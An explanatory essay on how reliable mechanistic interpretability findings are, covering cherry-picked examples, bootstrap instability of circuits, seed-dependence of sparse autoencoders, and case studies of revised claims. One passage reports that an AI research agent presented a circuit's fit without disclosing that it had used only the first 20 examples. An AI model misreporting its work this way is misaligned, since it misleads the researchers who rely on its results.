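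Low success rates matter most when an auditor uses the method to look for harmful mechanisms. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model contains one, and her method would reveal it a quarter of the time if it exists. If she finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.80), or about 16 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point qualitatively, and caution against exaggerating how ready their methods are for safety audits.

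A success rate of a quarter may be plenty for generating hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues argue that guessing the right hypothesis will often be the hardest step, and report that when the method works, a trained reader can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one to two hours. If failures take as long, each explained prompt takes four to eight hours, which is still fast for research.

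Researchers who study SAEs can report a success rate more easily, because a dictionary is a finite list they can sample from. Heap and colleagues, for instance, sampled 100 features from each of their SAEs. If 70 of 100 random features are interpretable, the true share is probably between 60 and 78 per cent, even in a dictionary of 30 million. Other researchers narrow the list first. Enkhbayar's knockoff study kept the 512 most active of 32,768 features, so its results describe only that 1.6 per cent. The 2023 survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* notes that the methods it reviewed looked only at the most salient neurons.

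Random samples often miss rare features. If one feature in a thousand has some property, a random sample of a hundred will contain none with that property about 90 per cent of the time. A researcher who wants a feature that tracks deception therefore has to search for it, and can then report how many features she looked through.

Steering gives a researcher even more to choose from. With ten prompts, eight strengths and five outputs for each combination, she has 400 outputs, and a direction that works 1 per cent of the time will produce four striking ones. Lan and colleagues warn that steering may work less well on inputs unlike those used to develop it, and recommend testing on diverse benchmarks. Chosen outputs are more useful when the researcher reports what it took to get them. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento" instead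 of "Austin" for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They noted that swaps needed a stronger push when the replacement was not a US state.

### What audits have counted

Nobody seems to have counted how often mechanistic interpretability papers state how many prompts, features or layers the researchers tried. The closest audit covers explainable AI, the wider field of methods for explaining machine learning models. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced such a method. One in three evaluated the method only with individual examples that looked convincing, and one in five tested it with users.

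They also cite the argument that an explanation may look unreasonable either because the method is faulty or because the network itself reasons badly, and that nobody can tell which by looking. A researcher who publishes only the explanations that look sensible may therefore discard cases in which the network does something strange, and make the network look more reasonable than it is.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a much lower rate of human testing, 0.7 per cent. The researchers took 237 papers whose keywords suggested that people had taken part, found evidence from a human evaluation in 54 per cent of them, and calculated those papers as a share of all explainable AI papers. The two audits' figures differ by a factor of almost thirty, probably in large part because they use different denominators. The keyword search may also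 have missed some evaluations.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked mechanistic interpretability papers for identification assumptions, the conditions under which a causal test supports a claim. One such condition is that patching does not activate a dormant pathway. None of the ten papers they read had a section on these assumptions, and none included a test that they judged able to falsify its claim. They chose the ten deliberately and say that the sample can't show how common the problem is. Two coders also found no such section in a further 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details and could not have seen a section in the main text.

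An audit based only on papers will miss some selective use of examples. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluates interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. In one case, an AI research agent reported how well a circuit for predicting acronyms matched the full model, without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples. The evaluation system found the discrepancy when it ran the test on the whole dataset. Of the work examined, 23.3 per cent failed a check that the implementation matched the plan.

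### When one example is enough

Some claims need only one example. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. It also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for sums with days and months. If the circles are real, the title is true no matter how many one-dimensional features the researchers passed over to find them.

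In *My Research Process*, Neel Nanda (2025) says that researchers who want evidence for a hypothesis should study randomly sampled cases, or at least several if there are few to choose from, because it is so easy to cherry-pick without noticing. He makes an exception for the hypothesis that at least one example of something exists, and illustrates it with the finding on the subspace patching illusion, from a study he co-wrote. He is also happy for researchers to spend time on a single prompt while still exploring. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, he asks authors to say how cherry-picked their examples are and ideally to include random ones. He also says that the single example behind an existence claim must be trustworthy.

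A large search makes that harder. The same essay recommends that researchers who are exploring distrust any result that doesn't reach p < 0.001. Testing 144 attention heads at that threshold produces 0.14 false positives on average, but testing 32,768 SAE features produces about 33. A researcher who picks one example from that many features has to test it again on new data.

A claim that a structure exists can also misdescribe the structure. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the weekday circle in ordinary text, where activations sometimes fall between two days. These activations could be positions on the ring, or the surrounding text could have shifted them. The researchers report collecting 49,678 excerpts ending in a weekday. They used 16,879 to locate the weekday representation and the other 32,799 for the analysis, with no document in both groups. They also put each of the seven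 days into every excerpt, leaving the rest of the text unchanged, to separate the effect of the day from that of its context.

Researchers can easily slip from claiming that a mechanism exists to claiming that it is common. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs, but they also write that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" works through several reasoning steps internally. Chosen prompts can show that it sometimes does so, but supporting "routinely" requires a count over prompts that nobody picked for their results. A researcher can tell which kind of claim she has made by asking whether it would still hold if the next ten prompts showed no sign of the mechanism. That result would contradict "Claude plans its rhymes" but not "Claude planned the rhyme in this poem".

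## How much would a result change with other data, seeds or settings?

A researcher usually runs a method once and publishes the circuit or feature it returns. She might have got a different result with another random seed, other settings, other prompts or the same prompts worded differently. Statisticians call a procedure that turns data into an answer an estimator, and they study how much its answers vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating interpretability methods in the same way.

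Adding more prompts of the same kind makes a result depend less on which prompts the researcher happened to sample, but it doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the seed, the settings or the template used to write all the prompts.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measures this variation for edge attribution patching (EAP) and an improved version, EAP-IG, which find circuits automatically. Both treat a network as a graph in which an edge connects one component to a later one. Scoring an edge exactly means patching the activation that passes along it and measuring how much the output changes, which takes two runs of the model for each edge on each prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million runs.

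EAP avoids most of these runs by estimating the change. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with the activation. Suppose the output is *a*², where *a* is the activation, and patching lowers *a* from 3 to 1. The output drops by 8, from 9 to 1. The gradient at 3 is 6, so EAP predicts a drop of 6 × 2 = 12. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two states. Here the average is 4, which gives the correct drop of 4 × 2 = 8. The method then combines each edge's scores across the prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit.

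The researchers ran this whole procedure on 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts. Each sample was drawn at random from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 14 have a Jaccard index of 14/26, or 0.54.

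The average over all models and tasks was 0.56. The table gives the separate results and how often the circuit and the full model gave different answers.

| Task | Model | Average overlap | Different answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11 |
| Indirect object | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 66 |
| Indirect object | Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 69 |
| Greater-than | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 21 |
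| Greater-than | Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.33 | 21 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 80 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 75 |

Four of the six Llama circuits gave different outputs from the model on most prompts. Their instability partly reflects how badly the method worked there, so it is weak evidence of how much a good circuit would vary. The greater-than circuits are better evidence, because they matched the model on about 80 per cent of prompts and still overlapped by less than half.

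The researchers tentatively suggest that a circuit should reach an average overlap of 0.8 to count as stable. This is a strict standard for small circuits. Replacing one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers the overlap to 5/7, or about 0.71.

New datasets from the same generator gave an average overlap of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. The researchers suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. But a bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new data, so it is odd that new data gave much steadier circuits. On the indirect object task, Llama 3.2 1B's circuits disagreed with the model on 66 per cent of prompts in the bootstrap experiment and 15 per cent with new datasets. The two experiments may therefore have differed in some other way, and the bootstrap figure of 0.56 could be too pessimistic.

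The scores of individual edges also varied a lot between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score was often about half its average, and with EAP it was often larger than the average. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce even the EAP error to about a tenth of the average. However, the method then keeps only some edges, and a small error is enough to add or remove a borderline one. The researchers expect the same problem in any method that averages varying scores and applies a cut-off.

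### Bootstrapping a small circuit

Suppose the invented researcher has four prompts and three candidate edges, and she keeps any edge with an average score of at least 1.

| Edge | Scores on prompts 1 to 4 | Average | Share of resampled circuits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 1, 2 | 2.00 | 100 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 2.00 | 68 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0.75 | 26 |

Her original circuit contains edges A and B, which have the same average. She draws four prompts with replacement and gets prompts 2, 2, 1 and 3. Prompt 4 is missing, so B's average falls to zero and only A stays in the circuit. Another draw includes prompt 4 twice, which raises C's average to 1.5 and puts all three edges in the circuit.

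The last column gives the result over every possible draw. Her original circuit reappears in only 42 per cent of draws, and the average overlap between two resampled circuits is about 0.68. She can report that A is reliable and that B depends on a single prompt, and then examine prompt 4. With a real circuit she would use hundreds of prompts and at least 100 resamples, and report the share of resamples in which each edge appears.

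### The choice of corruption and metric

The result of activation patching can depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. A researcher can swap a key word for a similar one, such as turning "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in", or add random noise to the vectors that represent the key words. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods while looking for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. With noise, the effect of patching the MLPs had a clear peak around layer 16, in line with an earlier claim that facts are recalled in the early-middle layers, but with swapped words the peak was hardly noticeable.

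Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the network's normal workings. On ordinary indirect object prompts, the name mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After noise, the heads put 0.26 and 0.21 on the two names. When the researchers swapped a name instead, the heads behaved normally and attended to the other name. They recommended swapping words where possible, though they did not claim that results from noise were illusory.

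They also found that measuring probabilities can hide components that push a model away from the right answer. In their swapped prompts, the original answer already had a probability of only 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. For this reason, they missed one of the two known harmful heads in the indirect object circuit when they measured probabilities. They detected both heads with the logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

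### Eighty-seven per cent of what?

Faithfulness scores also depend on the choice of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* re-examines the score of 87 per cent for the indirect object circuit, which came from replacing whole heads with averages at particular token positions. When the researchers replaced individual edges instead, the median score rose to well over 100 per cent, meaning the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Ablating at every token position lowered the score, as did using activations from other prompts instead of averages.

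The result can also depend on whether researchers average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives the circuit a score of 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5 per cent. The original study averaged first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores on the real prompts. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero. Although the circuit matched the model on average, it failed to do so on many individual prompts.

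Some of these differences arise because different ablations measure different things, not because of errors. Setting a component's output to zero removes everything it carries, including information that is the same in every prompt, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Replacing the output with an average keeps that information. Zeros are therefore better for studying how the model predicts that a name comes next, and averages are better for studying only how it selects which name. Seven earlier studies of circuits and localisation each used a different combination of choices, so readers can't directly compare their scores.

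In the newer work on EAP-IG, settings also affected the results of automatic methods. Two versions of the method differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in what they used to replace activations. For the instruction-tuned Llama model on the greater-than task, one returned 28 edges and the other returned 10. The two circuits shared only three edges, but they disagreed with the model on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts, so faithfulness gave no reason to prefer either one.

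Across 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, found with many combinations of settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30 per cent of the circuits and a handful in more than 80 per cent. So all the circuits left out most of the network as irrelevant to the task, and most shared a small core of edges, but the other edges included varied a lot with the settings.

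### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

SAE training starts from random weights, so the result may depend on the seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds and reported that its training runs were robust to the choice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. An algorithm paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. A pair counted as shared if the two SAEs' directions for detecting the feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1), and so did their directions for writing it back.

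"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differ only in their random seed. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of a Pythia model shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret, so another run may miss even a readable feature. A researcher who finds no feature for deception in one SAE therefore can't conclude that the network doesn't represent deception.

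SAEs trained with the older penalty on total activation were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each input.

In a later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found higher agreement between runs. On average, a feature had a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in nearly every run and about 10 per cent in almost none. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the dictionaries were half the size, the activations came from a different model and the matching rule was looser. Training for ten times longer left about 8 per cent of features unstable.

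The unstable features mattered less to the network. Removing them worsened the SAE's reconstruction much less than removing stable features, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity.

They also found that the unstable features of different runs covered much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions differed. Similarly, a position on a map can be described by how far north and east it is, or by how far north-east and north-west. In an artificial network with a group of features confined to a plane, the SAEs recovered the plane but divided it into different directions from run to run, and those features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

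Seed stability can also reveal a problem that interpretability scores don't. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs on random networks can get good scores. Gerasimov and colleagues also saw high scores on a random GPT-2, but very few of its SAE features were stable across seeds.

### Steering that works on average

A steering vector can have a large average effect and still push many inputs the wrong way. Suppose that, out of 100 inputs, it raises the score for the desired answer by 2 on 55 and lowers it by 1 on the other 45. The average effect is then +0.65.

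In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 multiple-choice datasets in two chat models, with strengths from −1.5 to +1.5. For each input, they fitted a line to show how the preference for the target answer changed with steering strength. For several behaviours, nearly half the inputs had a negative slope, meaning that steering had the opposite of its intended effect.

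Part of the variation came from the question format. Some behaviours were easier to steer when the target answer was option A and others when it was B, even though the researchers had balanced the options in the training data. Steering vectors still worked reasonably well under different system and user prompts, but on average less well than under the original ones.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is more reliable when the activation differences between individual pairs of examples point in a similar direction to the final vector, and when the activations for the two opposite behaviours form clearly separate clusters. Researchers can check both conditions before steering a model, which could help them predict failures.

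### The cost, and very large effects

Bootstrapping can take almost no extra compute. If a method scores each prompt separately, as EAP-IG does, the researcher can save the scores and resample them without running the model again. For GPT-2 small and 500 prompts, that is about 16 million numbers, which fit easily on a laptop. Other methods remove edges one at a time and test each removal on the whole dataset, so 100 resamples take 100 times as much compute. Researchers can't repeat months of manual inspection 100 times, but they can still score the published edges of the resulting circuit on resampled prompts. Training another SAE takes as much compute as training the first, so large dictionaries are the hardest to retest.

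A very large effect can do without error bars when the researcher chose the component in advance and the only doubt is about which prompts she sampled. In the invented example, the attention head restored 50 per cent of the difference, and random heads restored 3 per cent. Even if the result varied across her 200 pairs with a standard deviation of 40 points, the 95 per cent interval would run only from about 44 to 56, so an error bar would not have changed her conclusion that this head is unusual.

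GPT-2 small's circuit for subject-verb agreement was identical in all 100 resamples, which also seems to support the reply. But the same results show no divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's, which is hard to reconcile with the circuit's 8 per cent error rate, so this result needs checking.

A large effect offers less protection against the other sources of variation. Resampling the invented researcher's pairs could not have exposed her mistake about the first noun, because the subject came first in all of them. It also would not have shown that the faithfulness score of 87 per cent could exceed 100 with a different ablation. For steering, plotting one dot per input takes no extra computing and would show which inputs moved the wrong way.

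## Which prominent claims were later weakened or contradicted?

Resampling can show that a result is unstable, but not that researchers have misinterpreted a stable one. Such misinterpretations have affected several well-known findings. In these cases, the experiments mostly worked, but researchers drew the wrong conclusions from them. Other problems come from the method itself, such as patching a subspace that activates a dormant pathway, scoring SAE features that a random network would also produce, or training a crosscoder (an SAE fitted to two models at once) that shows differences the models don't have.

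### How small networks combine permutations

A permutation of five items is a way of reordering them, and there are 120. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to take two permutations, *a* and *b*, and output the single permutation *ab* that has the same effect as applying both. They also trained networks on other groups, which are mathematical systems whose elements combine according to similar rules.

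They claimed that the networks multiply matrices. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation *a* so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them in its hidden layer. It then scores each candidate answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *c*. For the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

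The evidence looked strong. Two representations predicted 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's 120 outputs, and the loss fell by 70 per cent when the researchers replaced the outputs with that prediction. The input embeddings contained almost nothing except those two representations. Removing the directions for ρ(ab) in the more important representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing at random.

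Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They plotted the raw inputs to single neurons and noticed that each neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to cosets, or equal-sized blocks of a group. One coset, for example, contains the 24 permutations that put item 5 in first place.

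In the coset account, a neuron gives *a* a score of −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on its coset, gives *b* a similar score, and adds the two. The sum is zero exactly when the combined permutation puts item 5 first. Other neurons check other items and positions, and 25 such checks are enough to identify any permutation without matrix multiplication.

Most of the earlier evidence fitted this account too, because a network that counts shared cosets produces outputs that correlate with the traces. Stander and colleagues could not replicate the rest. They found no lookup table of matrices and no matrix multiplication, except in the simplest representation, which records only whether a permutation is odd or even. They also tested a prediction that separates the two accounts. The network's neurons pass on positive sums and turn negative ones into zero. If the neurons serve to distinguish zero from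 nonzero sums, as the coset account holds, they should work better when they output the sum's absolute value instead. When Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks, the average loss fell and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. The matrix account does not predict this improvement.

Ten months later, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024; not the Wu who replied to Makelov and colleagues about patching) reconciled the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that the networks had learned small sets of vectors, and that the representation matrices only rearrange the vectors within each set. For permutations of five items, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron that reads off where a matrix sends one of these vectors is a combination of matrix entries, as the first group had said,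 and is constant on cosets, as the second had said. Both groups were right about individual neurons, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine to give the answer.

Wu and colleagues tested their own account by writing a program that uses it to prove a lower limit on a network's accuracy without trying every input. If the account leaves out something important, the program can't prove much. Across 100 networks, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of them. It guaranteed nothing for about half, and many of those turned out not to match the account. A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network, although the researchers accept that their translation of the coset account may have been too pessimistic.

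The coset group's interventions also appeared to support the coset account when they were repeated on a network where that account could not be true. The interventions could have refuted the account, but passing them was only weak evidence for it.

Lan and colleagues begin their argument for auditing with this dispute and attribute the conflicting conclusions to methodological inconsistencies. But the second group had copied the first group's architecture and task exactly. The two groups found different real patterns in the same kind of network, and each inferred a complete algorithm from one of them.

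Chughtai and colleagues could have caught the problem with an experiment whose result would differ between the rival algorithms. Their ablations removed directions that the coset algorithm also needs, so both algorithms predicted the damage. The necessary change to the neurons would have taken a line or two of code, but they would have had to think of cosets first. The second group got that idea by plotting the raw inputs to individual neurons.

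### Where a language model stores facts

Kevin Meng and colleagues claimed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) that language models store facts in the MLPs of their middle layers. They identified these layers using causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject's name with noise. They also introduced ROME, which overwrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP.

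"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presented its editing results as confirmation of its tracing results. ROME worked best when applied at the last token of the subject's name, and its edits carried over best to other prompts at layer 18, which agreed well with the tracing. The researchers concluded that they understood "not only where factual associations are stored, but also how". With ordinary further training, GPT-J learned every new fact but got nearly 90 per cent of prompts about neighbouring facts wrong, whereas ROME avoided most of this damage.

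Eleven months later, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues examined the inference. They pointed out that a successful edit at the suggested place doesn't show that the place is necessary or the best one to edit, or that editing works better where tracing gives a stronger signal. When they compared tracing results with editing success fact by fact, tracing wasn't useful for choosing which MLP layer to edit to overwrite a fact. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result for that fact.

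Tracing might point to layer 5 for one fact and layer 20 for another, even though both are easiest to overwrite at layer 6. Averaged over thousands of facts, the tracing and editing curves could still peak in roughly the same region. A researcher who compared only the averages would see agreement, although tracing a particular fact would not tell her where to edit it.

Doubts also grew about what the edits change. An earlier group had claimed to find individual "knowledge neurons" because turning them up or down made a fact more or less likely. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested that approach alongside ROME. ROME reliably changed the sentence it was aimed at, but scored much lower when the researchers reversed the relation or used synonyms. They could also use it to change grammar, making GPT-2 XL assign a higher probability to "is" than to "are"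 after "The authors near the taxi drivers". They concluded that the edits act on brittle patterns of tokens, not on anything that deserves to be called knowledge.

ROME can still change a model's answer to a given prompt, and middle-layer MLPs still matter on average under the original kind of noise. Zhang and Nanda found, however, that the peak in those layers nearly vanished when they swapped words instead of adding noise. The evidence no longer supports inferring where a fact is stored from a successful edit. The researchers could have caught this by checking whether tracing predicted the best layer to edit for each fact. They had already tried editing at many layers, so this would probably have needed little more than another analysis.

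The correction has had only a limited effect on practice. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tests four editing methods, including ROME, on a two-layer model trained on artificial facts. The researchers justified editing the first MLP with causal tracing, which scored it higher than the second. Hase and colleagues had questioned that use of tracing almost two years earlier.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

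Othello is a board game in which players turn over each other's pieces. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. They claimed that it still tracked the state of the board, and that it did so non-linearly. A non-linear representation would be an exception to the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions.

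The researchers trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on about a fifth of squares, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong on fewer than 2 per cent. They then used the non-linear probes to change the model's internal representation of the board, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. This was good causal evidence that the model uses that representation.

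Five months later, Neel Nanda reported in a post that the representation was linear after all, and he developed the result with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The model labels squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes using these labels were almost perfect in the later layers, and the researchers could flip a square by adding a direction to the activations.

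Labelling pieces as black or white had hidden this because the players alternate. If the model marks the current player's pieces with +1 along some direction and the opponent's with −1, a black piece gets +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. Black and white pieces then both average about 0 over a game, so no single direction separates them. A probe with a hidden layer can compute whose turn it is and reverse the sign as needed.

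The main claim, that the model tracks the board and uses it, held up and became easier to demonstrate. Only the claim that the representation is non-linear was wrong. The original team could have discovered this by training one linear probe on black's turns and another on white's, which takes minutes. They shared their code and model, which helped others correct them quickly, and Wattenberg co-wrote both papers.

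### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2 because there are only 12 hours. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do it and claimed to have fully reverse engineered the algorithm. To add *a* and *b*, the network represents each number as an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and reads the answer from the resulting position. It does this on several circles at once, each with a different frequency, which is the number of times the numbers go round that circle.

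Researchers inferred the algorithm, later called the clock, from patterns in the weights and activations and from ablations that removed particular frequencies. It requires the network to multiply the coordinates of *a* by those of *b*, a step researchers attributed to attention.

Within five months, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks of a similar design often learn another algorithm instead, the pizza, which only averages the two points. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 both equal 2. Since 8 sits at 240 degrees and 6 at 180, their midpoint lies in the direction of 210 degrees. The midpoint for 1 and 1 lies at 30 degrees, directly opposite. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through these two midpoints, so the network can recover the answer from the line.

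The pizza algorithm, unlike the clock, fails for numbers on opposite sides of a circle, such as 1 and 7 on a circle of 12. Their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line, so it doesn't identify the answer. A pizza network therefore has to combine several circles, and its signal on each depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. Zhong and colleagues used this dependence to tell the two algorithms apart. Networks switched sharply from one to the other as the researchers varied the networks' width and attention strength, and many ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

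For two years the original claim seemed true of one design but too general for the rest. Then McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are different implementations of one abstract algorithm. In their account, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network picks the number that all the groups allow. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The networks use looser sets than exact remainders, but the principle is similar.

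Seven months later, much the same team went further, concluding in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the clock doesn't arise naturally at all. They downloaded two networks from the 2023 study, one labelled a clock and the other a pizza, and looked at the signals going into the neurons of the first layer after attention. In both, the signals for one frequency formed the flat disc that averaging produces, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance. The supposed clock's neurons were also most active when *a* and *b* were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of a pizza.

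They then trained at least 703 more networks and recorded the inputs that excited each neuron most. On a measure of how much the distributions of these inputs differ, networks of the clock design and the pizza design were only 0.02 apart. A plain network without attention was about 0.10 from the pizza design and 0.12 from the clock design. The difference between the clock and pizza designs was still statistically significant, so they are better described as "nearly the same" than "the same". The argument also depends on a simplified formula for how neurons respond, which fits well in the first layer, but later layers are more complicated. Nobody outside the team seems to have tested the stronger conclusion yet.

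The circles, the frequencies and the ablation results have all held up, but the middle step, where the network combines *a* and *b*, is still disputed. Correction took five months if the 2023 paper is right, or almost three years if the 2025 papers are. Nanda and colleagues could have caught the first problem by training a few variants of their network and checking whether the output depended on the distance between *a* and *b*. Zhong and colleagues could have avoided the second by examining whole groups of neurons in both of their networks, since they already had the evidence that later researchers downloaded.

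### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to improve at a task by using earlier text in the prompt. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

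"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 500th token of a text and its loss on the 50th. It gave six lines of evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning. The heads appear during a short period of training when this measure suddenly improves, and changing the architecture so that they form earlier or more easily also shifts the improvement. Ablating the heads in small models makes in-context learning much worse. Some induction heads in large models also do more than copy, for example by matching a phrase with its translation. The remaining two arguments were that the known mechanism could plausibly be extended to this looser matching, and that small and large models look alike on the measures available for both.

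Unusually, Olsson and colleagues split their claim by type of model and by strength, and graded the best argument for each part.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models with attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

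A reader can see from the table that the boldest claim, about most in-context learning in large models, has no causal support.

Later evidence weakened the claim that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models. A function-vector head produces an output that encodes the task. For example, if a prompt gives several words with their opposites, the output represents something like "give the opposite", and adding it to the activations on another prompt can make the model perform the task without examples. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated each kind of head, accuracy on tasks with a few worked examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models.

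Some heads score highly as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so ablating the strongest induction heads may also remove function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared those that also ranked highly as function-vector heads, the damage was much smaller. This overlap could easily have distorted the conclusions of an earlier ablation study of large models.

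The two studies contradict each other less directly than their titles suggest. A head that copies repeated names may matter a lot for loss late in a long text but little for accuracy on a task with worked examples. Induction heads exist, and they cause much of the effect that Olsson and colleagues measured in small models. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads begin training as induction heads, and speculated that the simpler mechanism helps models learn the more complex one. If so, induction heads would still be partly responsible for the sudden improvement during training.

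The correction took almost three years. An ablation study in larger models that measured performance on worked examples as well as loss would have led to it sooner. But researchers did not describe function-vector heads until 2023, so nobody could have run the full comparison in 2022. Olsson and colleagues could only acknowledge, as they did, that their evidence for large models was weak.

### A case from 2026

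The most recent case concerns multiplication on a clock face. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) used the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to analyse networks trained on this task. Networks trained on addition use a few frequencies, but the multiplication networks used all of them about equally. The paper did not attempt to work out the full algorithm. Another group derived a solution by hand that also needed every frequency. Together these results suggested that networks multiply in a different and less interpretable way than they add.

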